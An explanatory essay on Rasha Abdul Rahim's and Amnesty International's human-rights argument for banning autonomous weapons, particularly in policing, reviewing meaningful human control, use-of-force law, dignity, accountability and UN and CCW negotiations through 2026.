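# Rasha Abdul Rahim's human-rights case for banning autonomous weapons

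## Rasha Abdul Rahim, autonomous weapons and the two bodies of law

Rasha Abdul Rahim is a specialist in human rights and arms control who worked for many years at Amnesty International. She argues that weapons that select people and use force on them without meaningful human control would violate human-rights law, in policing as well as in war, and that states should ban them by treaty. Most public argument about such weapons concerns the battlefield, but she gives equal weight to their use by police.

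Abdul Rahim came to autonomous weapons through the arms trade. After a degree in modern and medieval languages at Cambridge, she took a master's in international relations and diplomacy at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London. She found a job at Amnesty while still studying for the master's, as she recalled in *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, a short career interview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. She moved between several teams before settling in the arms control team, where she worked on the use and transfer of armed drones and on the campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 agreement that sets rules for international sales of conventional weapons. The Forum on the Arms Trade's professional profile, also titled *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, lists among her publications *Deadly Assistance* (2018), an Amnesty report on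 European states' role in American drone strikes.

Abdul Rahim began working on autonomous weapons in 2013, when Amnesty joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and she later joined the campaign's steering committee. By August 2018 she was Amnesty's researcher and adviser on artificial intelligence and human rights (Euronews 2018). By April 2019 she was deputy director of Amnesty Tech, the organisation's programme on technology and human rights, where she ran the work on AI and big data alongside the work on weapons. She also has a graduate diploma in law, according to GISWatch's *Rasha Abdul-Rahim*. She later became the programme's director. By early 2025 Damini Satija was interim director, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI / Panelist*.

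The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for her later argument. In the career interview she concedes that change can be slow, with "gargantuan economic and political forces stacked against you", but she concludes from earlier arms-control campaigns that persistent campaigners can win governments over. The precedent is limited because the treaty regulates the sale of weapons that states intend to keep, while a ban on autonomous weapons would require states to renounce weapons that several of them are developing.

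Most of the argument she made in her own name is in two sources from 2019. One is an interview in *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a Future of Life Institute podcast recorded at the United Nations in Geneva during a meeting on these weapons and released that April. The other is her chapter *The weaponisation of AI* in the yearbook *Global Information Society Watch*. Journalists and Amnesty's press office also quoted her, as in Amnesty International's *UN: Decisive action needed to ban killer robots* (2018).

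The fullest legal treatment is Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing published in April 2015 that names no individual author. Abdul Rahim had been working on the subject for two years and may have contributed to it, but only the organisation can be held to its wording. Her chapter cites the briefing in its first footnote, covers much of the same ground and ends with a demand made on Amnesty's behalf. The two agree on nearly everything, but the chapter is the one she signed, and the briefing shows that its argument was already Amnesty's policy. Her complaint about policing also repeats an earlier Amnesty one. In 2015 Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* called the likelihood of police use "widely overlooked". Three years later, in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*,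 Abdul Rahim called it "largely overlooked".

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Abdul Rahim's chapter defines autonomous weapons as those "capable of selecting and applying force against targets without meaningful control". Automating other functions, such as steering around obstacles or returning to base when the battery runs low, does not make a machine an autonomous weapon under this definition.

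Abdul Rahim treats autonomy as a continuum. A remotely piloted drone is near one end. Its operator may be thousands of kilometres away, but still watches the screen, picks the target and fires. Semi-autonomous weapons are further along. They may patrol a route or follow a moving object by themselves, but a person still decides whether to shoot. At the far end, software selects the target and triggers the attack. Abdul Rahim warns against confusing these fully autonomous weapons with the drones already familiar from the news. But she also said in The Week's *Amnesty International is already pushing to ban killer robots* that robots like those drones "are only one step away from being autonomous". On her continuum, that step is removing the human decision to use force, which may not require a new airframe, gun or camera.

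Governments usually speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but Abdul Rahim and Amnesty International deliberately leave out "lethal". In its briefing, Amnesty explained that engineers can design these systems to subdue people as well as to kill them, and that police forces can use them as well as armies. A treaty confined to lethal weapons would not cover a machine that picked out demonstrators and fired pepper balls at them, but Abdul Rahim's definition would. The wider term also reflects that less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and electric-shock darts, sometimes kill.

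One difference in wording between the briefing and the chapter has some legal weight. Amnesty in 2015 described a weapon that attacks without effective or meaningful human control "that can ensure the lawful use of force". That clause makes the absence of a legal safeguard part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the conclusion that such weapons are unlawful follows rather too easily. Abdul Rahim's shorter definition in 2019 omits the clause. She therefore has to make the harder but better argument, showing separately that a weapon without human control would break the law.

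### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the regulation of weapons. Its *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems* starts from existing practice, in which people expect a human to control when, where and how a weapon is used, as well as its effects. Article 36 considers this expectation implicit in current law on the use of force and worries that growing autonomy will erode it.

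Abdul Rahim explains the idea through a case of nominal control, in which a machine identifies a target by itself and a human operator presses a button to release the weapon. The operator performs the last physical act, but the judgement that this particular person should be shot came from the software. If the operator cannot independently check that judgement, pressing the button adds little beyond a delay. A weapon can therefore still meet her definition when a human is involved, if that human does not decide anything.

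No treaty specifies how much more than a button-press would be enough, and Amnesty International acknowledged in 2015 that the term had no agreed legal definition. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch who appeared on the same podcast as Abdul Rahim, named some elements on which discussions were beginning to converge: the operator needs enough information to decide whether to use the weapon, the weapon has to behave predictably and reliably, and it should not operate too far in time or space from the person who deployed it. She expected negotiators to work out the rest.

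That is a reasonable way to draft a treaty, but it leaves a gap in the case for one. If an autonomous weapon is a weapon without meaningful human control, then the scope of the ban depends on a term that states have yet to define, and a government could endorse the principle while taking it to mean only that a person presses a button. This is harder to resolve because Abdul Rahim does not want to keep machines out of the process. She writes in her chapter that human control and autonomy are not mutually exclusive, and that the law is best served by combining people's strengths in legal and moral judgement with machines' strengths in speed, endurance and data processing. A system in which software proposes a target and an officer approves it could be the partnership she recommends or the empty formality she warns against, depending on what the officer could see, how long the officer had, and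 how often anyone in that position refused.

### Who may be attacked, and when

Two bodies of international law regulate killing by the state, and Abdul Rahim's case depends on the difference between them. Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies only in war. Human-rights law binds states in their treatment of individuals at all times, and outside armed conflict it alone governs police use of force.

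In war, a soldier may attack an enemy for being a combatant, even if the enemy is not threatening anyone at that moment. An army may bomb a barracks while the troops inside are asleep, but it may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the hostilities. The attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, take measures to limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack that would do them disproportionate harm.

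Human-rights law has no class of people whom the police may kill on sight. Its main provision on killing is article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, under which "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life". Police may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers who know that a wanted murderer is asleep in a house may not shoot him through the window, because he poses no imminent threat, even if he might kill again next week. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Abdul Rahim called this standard "a much higher threshold" than the one in humanitarian law.

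Proportionality has a different meaning in each body of law. In war, it means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack, without counting the lives of enemy combatants. In policing, it means weighing the force an officer uses against the threat posed by the suspect, whose life does count.

An autonomous weapon would have a different task under each body of law. Much of the debate about such weapons in war concerns whether software can tell a combatant from a civilian in a crowded and changing place. Abdul Rahim says that it cannot, and that it cannot judge proportionality either. She relies on Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who argued in 2013 that such decisions require common sense and a grasp of people's intentions. This part of her case is a forecast about technology, and perfect recognition might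 answer a good part of it. Her point about policing is more robust, because a system that identified every person in a street without error would still not have established that any of them was about to kill someone, or that talking, waiting or stepping back would fail.

In practice, the two bodies of law overlap. The right to life still applies in war, but humanitarian law then generally determines which killings count as arbitrary, as Amnesty International explained with reference to the International Court of Justice. Soldiers also do police work, and weapons built for war are used in operations against crime. The situation determines which threshold applies, regardless of who uses force or what weapon they use. An autonomous weapon bought for the battlefield but sent to patrol a city at peace would have to meet the stricter standard of human-rights law.

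Others had brought human-rights law into the discussion before Abdul Rahim. Heyns had urged states to consider both bodies of law together, and Human Rights Watch published a report on the human-rights implications of these weapons in 2014. Amnesty credited both Heyns and Human Rights Watch. Abdul Rahim and Amnesty added a sustained emphasis on law enforcement, including weapons that are not meant to kill.

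### A treaty forum made for war

The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), is ill suited to that emphasis. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons of war, and its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014. The coalition that pressed for those talks, now called Stop Killer Robots, began in 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban. It now calls for a legally binding instrument that combines prohibitions with regulations and preserves meaningful human control over the use of force, as set out in its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

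Article 1(2) of the CCW excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots" because they are not armed conflicts. In December 2001, states agreed that the treaty should cover civil wars as well as wars between states, but they kept this exclusion. A new protocol to the CCW could therefore ban an army from using an autonomous weapon in a civil war without restricting police use of the same weapon against rioters. Amnesty International asked states to set up a working group on human rights within the CCW and to raise the matter in the UN Human Rights Council as well.

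Abdul Rahim thought this limited mandate partly explained the silence about human rights in Geneva. She also thought it "disingenuous" to suppose that the weapons would stay in war zones. If armies use them, she said in the podcast, police will too. She compared them to drones, which states first flew for surveillance, then armed for war, and then used outside war as well. The history of drones doesn't prove that autonomous weapons will follow the same path, but it makes it hard to treat a weapon's first purpose as a limit on its later use. She had more direct evidence too, since manufacturers were already designing remote-controlled machines for crowd control.

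## The legal argument and the police weapons behind it

### Riot robots and armed drones

The first machine Abdul Rahim named on the Future of Life Institute podcast was RiotBot, made by the Spanish company TechnoRobot. The company advertised it as the world's first robot designed specifically for riot control, and its website showed the robot carrying launchers for pepper balls, which release an irritant. Amnesty International had already obtained the company's brochure at Milipol, a security trade fair, in 2009, and included RiotBot in a table of seven weapons systems in its 2015 briefing.

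Her second example was the Skunk, a crowd-control drone that also fires pepper balls. There were reports that its maker had exported it to India and that it had been used there, but she noted that Amnesty had not verified them. The third example is the most telling because it needed no special product. During the 2018 protests at the Gaza border fence, Israeli forces loaded tear gas onto drones they already had and fired it at the crowd. Abdul Rahim concluded that such conversions are easy.

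She also mentioned the Guardium, an unmanned Israeli vehicle that patrols borders. According to Amnesty's table, it follows a programmed route and can react by itself to unscheduled events within set guidelines, but a person operates its weapons remotely. Abdul Rahim asked whether machines like this and the sentry guns on the border between the two Koreas would spread to other borders and be used against people trying to cross.

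Abdul Rahim made clear that none of these is an autonomous weapon under her definition, though the entry for the ShadowHawk in Amnesty's table is easy to misread. The ShadowHawk is an American drone that can carry a shotgun, a grenade launcher or a Taser. A Texas sheriff's office unveiled one in 2011, at first for surveillance. Amnesty counted it among systems with "fully autonomous functions", but the autonomous function was in the avionics, the electronics that fly the aircraft. A drone that flies itself is still semi-autonomous if a deputy decides whether to shoot.

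Abdul Rahim's examples show that police and border forces are willing to arm machines and use them from a distance, but not that these forces will give up the decision to fire. Amnesty wrote in 2015 that full autonomy was "only a matter of time" for such systems.

Events in Haiti since then support the first of these points and have been far more violent than anything she cited. Since March 2025, Haitian security forces have attacked gangs with quadcopters carrying explosives, often in densely populated parts of Port-au-Prince. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026) describes their support from Vectus Global, a private American military company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports 141 strikes and at least 1,243 deaths up to 21 January 2026. Human Rights Watch counted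 43 adult civilians and 17 children among the dead. There is no indication that the drones chose their own targets.

The count of 60 civilians, about one in twenty of the dead, relies on the law of war's distinction between civilians and fighters. If human-rights law governs the operation, the other deaths need justifying too, because belonging to a gang does not make someone a lawful target. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the situation a "full blown criminal insurgency", which shows how easily a police operation comes to look like a war. Abdul Rahim was right that armed drones would not stay on battlefields. But people appear to have directed these strikes, and if so, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped them.

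### What police must establish before they use force

Abdul Rahim sets out five requirements for potentially lethal force by police. The force must have a legal basis in line with international standards, be necessary to protect life, be a last resort, and be proportionate to the threat, and the officers must be accountable for it. Force that fails any one of these requirements is unlawful.

The UN Basic Principles turn these requirements into rules for officers. They are not a treaty, but Amnesty International argues that the substance of Principle 9, the rule on firearms, reflects binding law. Under Principle 4, police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only when those means have failed or have no prospect of working. Principle 9 limits firearms to a few situations, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means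 are not enough. It sets a higher threshold for shooting to kill, which must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

Suppose a machine armed with pepper balls and a gun is monitoring a protest march, and a hooded man near the front raises something long and dark. The machine first has to identify the object, which could be a knife, a phone on a stick or a cane. Good software might do this better than a nervous officer. If the object is a knife, the machine must then judge the man's intent, since he may be holding off someone who attacked him. Even if he does intend harm, the harm has to be imminent, and it isn't if he is twenty metres from the nearest person.

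Even then, Principle 4 requires the machine to try something other than force if it can. It might warn the man, ask him what he wants, or help the people around him move away. It has to understand his reply, or realise that he has not replied because he is deaf. If talking fails, or plainly would, the machine must choose the least harmful means likely to work and consider who is standing behind him. A pepper ball might be lawful where a bullet would not be. If he drops the knife, force is immediately no longer justified. Police must get medical help to anyone they have injured and notify the family, and someone must be held accountable for the decision.

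Recognising the knife is only one of these judgements, so better image recognition would not be enough. Abdul Rahim makes a stronger claim in her chapter, calling the skills behind a decision to use lethal force "inherently human skills which cannot be automated". A paragraph later, she says only that algorithms are "unlikely" to replicate the skills needed for less-lethal force. The briefing also shifts between "not possible" and "improbable". On the podcast, she said graduated force is difficult for machines "because machines work better in binaries".

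That reason was already imprecise in 2019, because image-recognition software produced graded scores, and it is weak now. Current AI models can describe a scene, compare several courses of action and ask a man to put down a knife in his own language. It is unclear whether they could do all this reliably in a frightened crowd, in bad light, with a life at stake, and fluent conversation is not evidence that they could. Amnesty also expected people to behave differently in front of a robot, because they could not negotiate with it or signal that they were giving up. A machine that can talk partly solves this problem, but only if people believe it understands them.

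Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, applies the same tests at much greater length. It is more cautious about the future, usually calling it "unlikely" that a machine could match human judgement, but this is still a forecast. It also sees "little prospect" at present of a system that could defuse a standoff as well as a person. This forecast looks the most vulnerable to recent progress in AI.

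Amnesty's position on the burden of proof is stronger. It asked states that want these weapons to show first that each specific use would be lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that interprets the ICCPR, took the same approach in General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life. In paragraph 65, it advised against developing autonomous weapons and putting them into operation "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6". Abdul Rahim quotes this passage in a footnote. It supports her doubts, but a state could meet its condition by proving its weapon lawful. The passage therefore fits a moratorium, Amnesty's fallback in 2015, better than a permanent ban.

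### Protest, privacy and equality

Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to protest, which article 21 of the ICCPR protects, even if they made no mistakes. She quotes Christof Heyns, the UN expert whose work she draws on throughout, who repeated the observation that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups d'état". A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs officers who will obey, and sometimes they refuse. An autonomous weapon under the government's control would remove that obstacle, and a more reliable weapon would remove it more completely. Human Rights Watch adds that the mere existence of such weapons could keep people from protesting. This is plausible, though it rests on an analogy with the fear that armed police already inspire.

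On the right of peaceful assembly, the law has moved towards Abdul Rahim's position since 2019. In its *General Comment 37 on the Right of Peaceful Assembly* (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force "shall never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Heyns was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the draft. Amnesty International's 2019 submission to the Committee, *The Right to Peaceful Assembly*, had one section on semi-autonomous weapons and another on fully autonomous weapons. According to the Committee's record of the drafting, one member was unsure which existing weapons counted as fully autonomous, and another, Ms Sancin, asked for "shall never" in place of "should never". The final text uses Sancin's stronger wording and, unlike General Comment 36, has no escape clause.

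The published prohibition on autonomous weapons at assemblies mentions only lethal force, not the less-lethal police weapons that most distinguish Abdul Rahim's case. An autonomous version of RiotBot could therefore escape it unless lawyers treated pepper balls as potentially lethal. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019), which records the experts' agreement that the text must prohibit autonomous weapons at assemblies, had described those weapons as able to deliver "lethal or less-lethal force". The Committee asks only for "great caution" with remote-controlled weapons, because they may escalate tensions, and holds the state fully responsible for them.

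Developers would need masses of personal data to train a weapon to pick out targets. Abdul Rahim argues that this would encourage indiscriminate surveillance, which can never be a proportionate interference with privacy under article 17. She also argues that if the data reflected old prejudices, the weapon would reproduce them, contrary to the guarantee of equality in article 26.

The strength of the privacy argument depends on the weapon's design. A gun that fired at anything warm crossing a fence would need hardly any personal data, though it would be worse in almost every other respect. The equality argument applies more widely. Human Rights Watch describes a scholar's test of an AI model of a kind that a weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased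 its confidence in that prediction. One test of one model does not give an error rate, but it shows that a system trained on ordinary bodies and movements can misread unusual ones. The obvious remedy is to collect more data about the people the system misreads. This may make the privacy problem worse, since it could mean watching marginalised groups more closely, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges.

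### Would a machine be calmer than an officer?

Defenders of autonomous weapons say machines would be faster and more accurate than people, and free of the panic and desire for revenge that lead people to kill unlawfully. The UN Secretary-General's summary of states' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), covers "potential benefits" as well as concerns.

Abdul Rahim calls the contrast between emotional humans and reliable machines a "false dichotomy". Machines are fallible too, because algorithms reflect human biases, and human emotions include empathy, which can lead to mercy. Human Rights Watch concedes that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but says they would also lack people's natural inhibition against killing.

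This reply shows that machines would be imperfect, which a serious defender of autonomous weapons can accept. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually behave better in war than human soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities. One of his reasons is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in uncertain situations, even at the risk of being shot, where a soldier might shoot first.

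Arkin was writing about war, but his argument may be stronger in policing. Principle 9 lets officers shoot in self-defence or in defence of others, and an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun may kill because he believes his own life is in danger. A robot has no life to defend, so it could not claim self-defence, and it could wait several seconds longer to see what the hooded man does. If robots shot fewer people by mistake than officers do, it would be hard to tell the families of people whom officers mistakenly shot under a ban that the ban had protected their relatives' rights.

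A remote-controlled robot also has the advantage Arkin describes. If the officer is watching from a van two streets away, nobody needs to shoot first to protect the officer, and a person still decides. Arkin's point is therefore a good reason to keep officers out of danger, but a much weaker reason to let a robot decide whether to shoot. Autonomy adds speed, the ability to work without a radio link, and the possibility of running many machines with few staff. Speed could matter if an attacker were about to stab a hostage, but in most encounters the Basic Principles call for patience. Abdul Rahim is worried partly because very few officers could then police a crowd. Amnesty similarly said in 2015 that it was unclear what police need could be met only by a weapon without meaningful human control.

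Remote control also has a drawback, as Haiti shows. An operator at a safe distance may be calmer but may also find it easier to kill. Abdul Rahim makes this criticism of armed drones, which she says have already begun to depersonalise force. The criticism applies whether or not the machine is autonomous.

### Dignity

Abdul Rahim said on the podcast that even if "by a miracle" a system could make all the judgements police law requires, it would still violate human dignity. In her view, a machine should not decide whether to end a life because it cannot appreciate the value of a life the way people can. She thought campaigners too often treated the dignity argument as an afterthought.

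Human Rights Watch develops the argument by separating the outcome of a killing from the process that leads to it. It holds that respect for a person's worth requires whoever kills them to understand what is being lost. Software cannot understand this, so the killing would be wrong even if the system never made an error. The report also objects that such a weapon reduces its target to data points, which developers choose long before anyone meets the person.

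The dignity argument is harder to defend because human killers often don't deliberate either. An officer who fires within half a second has not reflected on the value of the suspect's life. Defenders of the argument can reply that the officer could have hesitated, and that a person facing the police is entitled to be at the mercy of someone who could. This reply has some appeal, but if the machine would kill fewer people, it has to justify the additional deaths caused by relying on human officers. Someone who cares mainly about how many people die will find it unconvincing, and better technology won't settle the disagreement.

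The dignity argument also has a weaker legal basis than Abdul Rahim suggests. She speaks of a right to dignity and cites article 10 of the ICCPR, but that article protects "all persons deprived of their liberty", meaning detainees. It would protect prisoners from an armed robot, and TechnoRobot did have prisons in mind for RiotBot, but it would not protect demonstrators in the street. Amnesty's briefing also cited the preambles of the ICCPR and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which present dignity as the foundation of all the rights that follow. Human Rights Watch relies on the ICCPR's preamble and calls dignity a principle. On that reading, dignity can help a court interpret the right to life, but it is harder to use as a separate ground for a ban.

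Her wider definition of autonomous weapons raises a further problem. She frames the argument around decisions over life and death, so it applies less to a machine that fires pepper balls. The objection to treating people as data points would cover that machine and support her case better.

### Who answers for the machine

Principle 22 of the Basic Principles requires police to send a prompt, detailed report to the responsible authorities whenever force causes death or serious injury. Human-rights law also requires states to investigate, punish those responsible and compensate victims. Abdul Rahim asks whom a state would punish if an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully. A court cannot punish the machine. The programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could not reasonably have foreseen how it would act in every situation, and a commander without meaningful control could not have stopped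 it.

Human Rights Watch applies the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Under this doctrine, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates would break the law and failed to prevent or punish it. An operator may have had no way of knowing what the machine would do, and cannot punish it afterwards. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. In the United States, defence contractors are immune from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of known dangers.

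The accountability gap is real but limited, since courts could already convict people who deploy a weapon intending it to kill unlawfully, and the state answers for its police whatever equipment they use. Legislators could narrow the gap further by making a police force liable for any unlawful injury its machines cause, or by making it a crime to deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Such laws would secure compensation more easily than criminal punishment, because it would be unjust to convict a person for something they could not foresee. The accountability argument depends more on the technology than the dignity argument does, because a commander would have fewer excuses if the machine were more predictable.

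Amnesty's own evidence complicates the argument further. In its briefing, Amnesty cites American drone strikes in Pakistan, where people made every decision and there was a direct line of responsibility. Amnesty documented killings and repeatedly asked the United States to investigate them, but no investigation followed. It blames this partly on the distance between the operator and the strike, and infers that autonomy would increase that distance. But the example also shows that a government can refuse to hold anyone accountable even when it knows exactly who fired. A ban would ensure that there was a person to investigate, but the government would still have to be willing to investigate them.

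## The record of governments and companies

### Amnesty's objection to the forum

When the CCW's member states agreed in November 2013 to hold talks, they chose "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as the subject, to be considered "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". Because article 1(2) of the Convention excludes riots, the talks excluded them too, and Amnesty International objected to this in 2015. Croatia, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa and a few others had acknowledged the importance of human-rights law, but many states regarded the weapons as purely military.

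Amnesty proposed a working group within the CCW, rather than asking states to leave it, so that human-rights and arms-control experts could coordinate while states were still defining their terms. Amnesty's fallback was the moratorium from Christof Heyns's 2013 report, under which each state would stop testing, producing, acquiring and deploying these weapons until an international framework existed. Amnesty wanted the moratorium to cover less-lethal weapons as well.

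Article 1(2) is less of a legal obstacle than Amnesty's complaint suggests, because paragraph 7 of the same article allows newer protocols to set their own scope. States could therefore write one that applied to riots. But Amnesty was right about the politics, because the CCW decides by consensus and a single government that wanted to keep its police out of the treaty could block such a protocol. The UN Human Rights Council, the other forum Amnesty had suggested, took up the subject in 2022, but its resolution concerned new technologies "in the military domain", which again left out the police.

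### The dispute over binding rules

In August 2018, Abdul Rahim called on states meeting in Geneva to agree "an ambitious mandate" on autonomous weapons. In the press statement that quoted her, Amnesty International asked for legally binding standards to keep people at the centre of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and asked states to address police use too. Amnesty counted 26 states in favour of a total ban, and by 2019 Abdul Rahim counted 29. She named Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, France and Germany as the states blocking negotiations. France and Germany had instead offered a political declaration, which would state governments' intentions without legally binding them.

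Russia, one of the opponents, objected in a 2017 working paper that there were no working examples of such weapons to discuss and that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The United States, another opponent, argued in a 2018 paper that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths, for instance by making munitions more precise. The US Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In March 2026 both governments still maintained that existing law was enough.

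The argument that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary has some force, because using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is already unlawful. Abdul Rahim lends it some support by arguing that police use of autonomous weapons would violate current human-rights law. The best answer is that existing law mainly governs how states use force. It does not clearly stop a company from developing an autonomous weapon or a government from exporting one, whereas the ban that Amnesty wanted would cover development, production and transfer. Existing humanitarian law also does not expressly require a person to make the decision to attack, so a government that thought its weapon accurate enough could deploy it and call the deployment lawful.

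Abdul Rahim also accused the United Kingdom of defining autonomous weapons too narrowly to cover any real weapon. The Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". A drone that searches a field for anything shaped like a tank does not understand its commander's intentions, so Britain could promise never to own an autonomous weapon and still buy the drone. China's support for a ban in 2018 also depended on a narrow definition. Amnesty welcomed its call for a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons, but China's working paper covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once started, which few armies would want.

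In 2019 the CCW's member states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The fighting in Ukraine has since shown how little this restricts the use of autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026), which summarises an article by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, reports that ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in about 2024 and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. A Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip later killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

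These reports contradict Russia's old objection that there was nothing yet to regulate, though activists at the talks acknowledged that armies had used such drones in only a few cases. The guiding principles do not clearly forbid the Bakhmut attack, because a commander who launches a swarm into a chosen area can accept responsibility for the result without knowing whom the drones will kill.

### Votes in New York and a text in Geneva

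Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, although its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which had no power to negotiate a treaty. They were still closer to what Amnesty had asked for than anything in Geneva, because every UN member could attend and the discussion could extend to human-rights law.

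In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with the United States and Israel now among the opponents. Support remained high in October 2026, when 163 states backed a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Fewer states support a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the CCW conference the following month (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two figures are not directly comparable, because only 128 states belong to the CCW, but voting for more discussion plainly demands less of a government than committing to binding rules.

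The CCW's expert group had a mandate, ending in 2026, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin (2026) in March that progress was urgent. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

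### Policing and the new definition

The September text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. The expert group's draft from the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), did not mention loss of life in its definition.

The new definition is a significant step backwards for Abdul Rahim's case, because on its natural reading it excludes the less-lethal police weapons that hers covers. A lawyer could argue that the text includes any system "capable of" causing death in this way, but a police force buying such a weapon would answer that the manufacturer designed it not to kill.

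The December draft also opened with a phrase limiting the definition to the scope of the CCW, and so to armed conflict. The phrase was in square brackets because states had not agreed on it. The definition has never covered policing, and the only UN text to prohibit autonomous weapons at protests is still the Human Rights Committee's non-binding comment on assembly.

Other parts of the drafting fit her case better. Under the December draft, a weapon could still count as autonomous if a person had set the parameters of its targets. For example, an officer who told a machine to attack anyone carrying a rifle would not have decided to attack a particular person. This matches Abdul Rahim's objection to nominal control. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, called the definition in a later draft "workable and principled" and urged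 states not to reduce its scope.

The final definition may also cover more than the weapon itself. It refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The old wording would have excluded a weather station that sent data to a missile battery, because the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor that finds a target, a separate program that confirms it and a third machine that fires could together form an autonomous weapon, even if nobody designed them as a unit. The group's chair said the new phrase had the same meaning as the old one, but Sari doubts it. The difference affects whether the definition covers software that analyses targets but does not fire at them.

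### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year.

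The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets. On the last night, the majority made one concession after another. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

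Løvold has an interest in blaming the opponents, but Farge's (2026) Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, supports Løvold's main points. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC responded by renewing its call for binding rules.

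Abdul Rahim's 2019 complaint that a few states were blocking negotiations was still accurate in 2026, though the list of states had changed. In September Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the key opponents. France, Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom were not on its list, but they would not necessarily sign the kind of treaty she wants.

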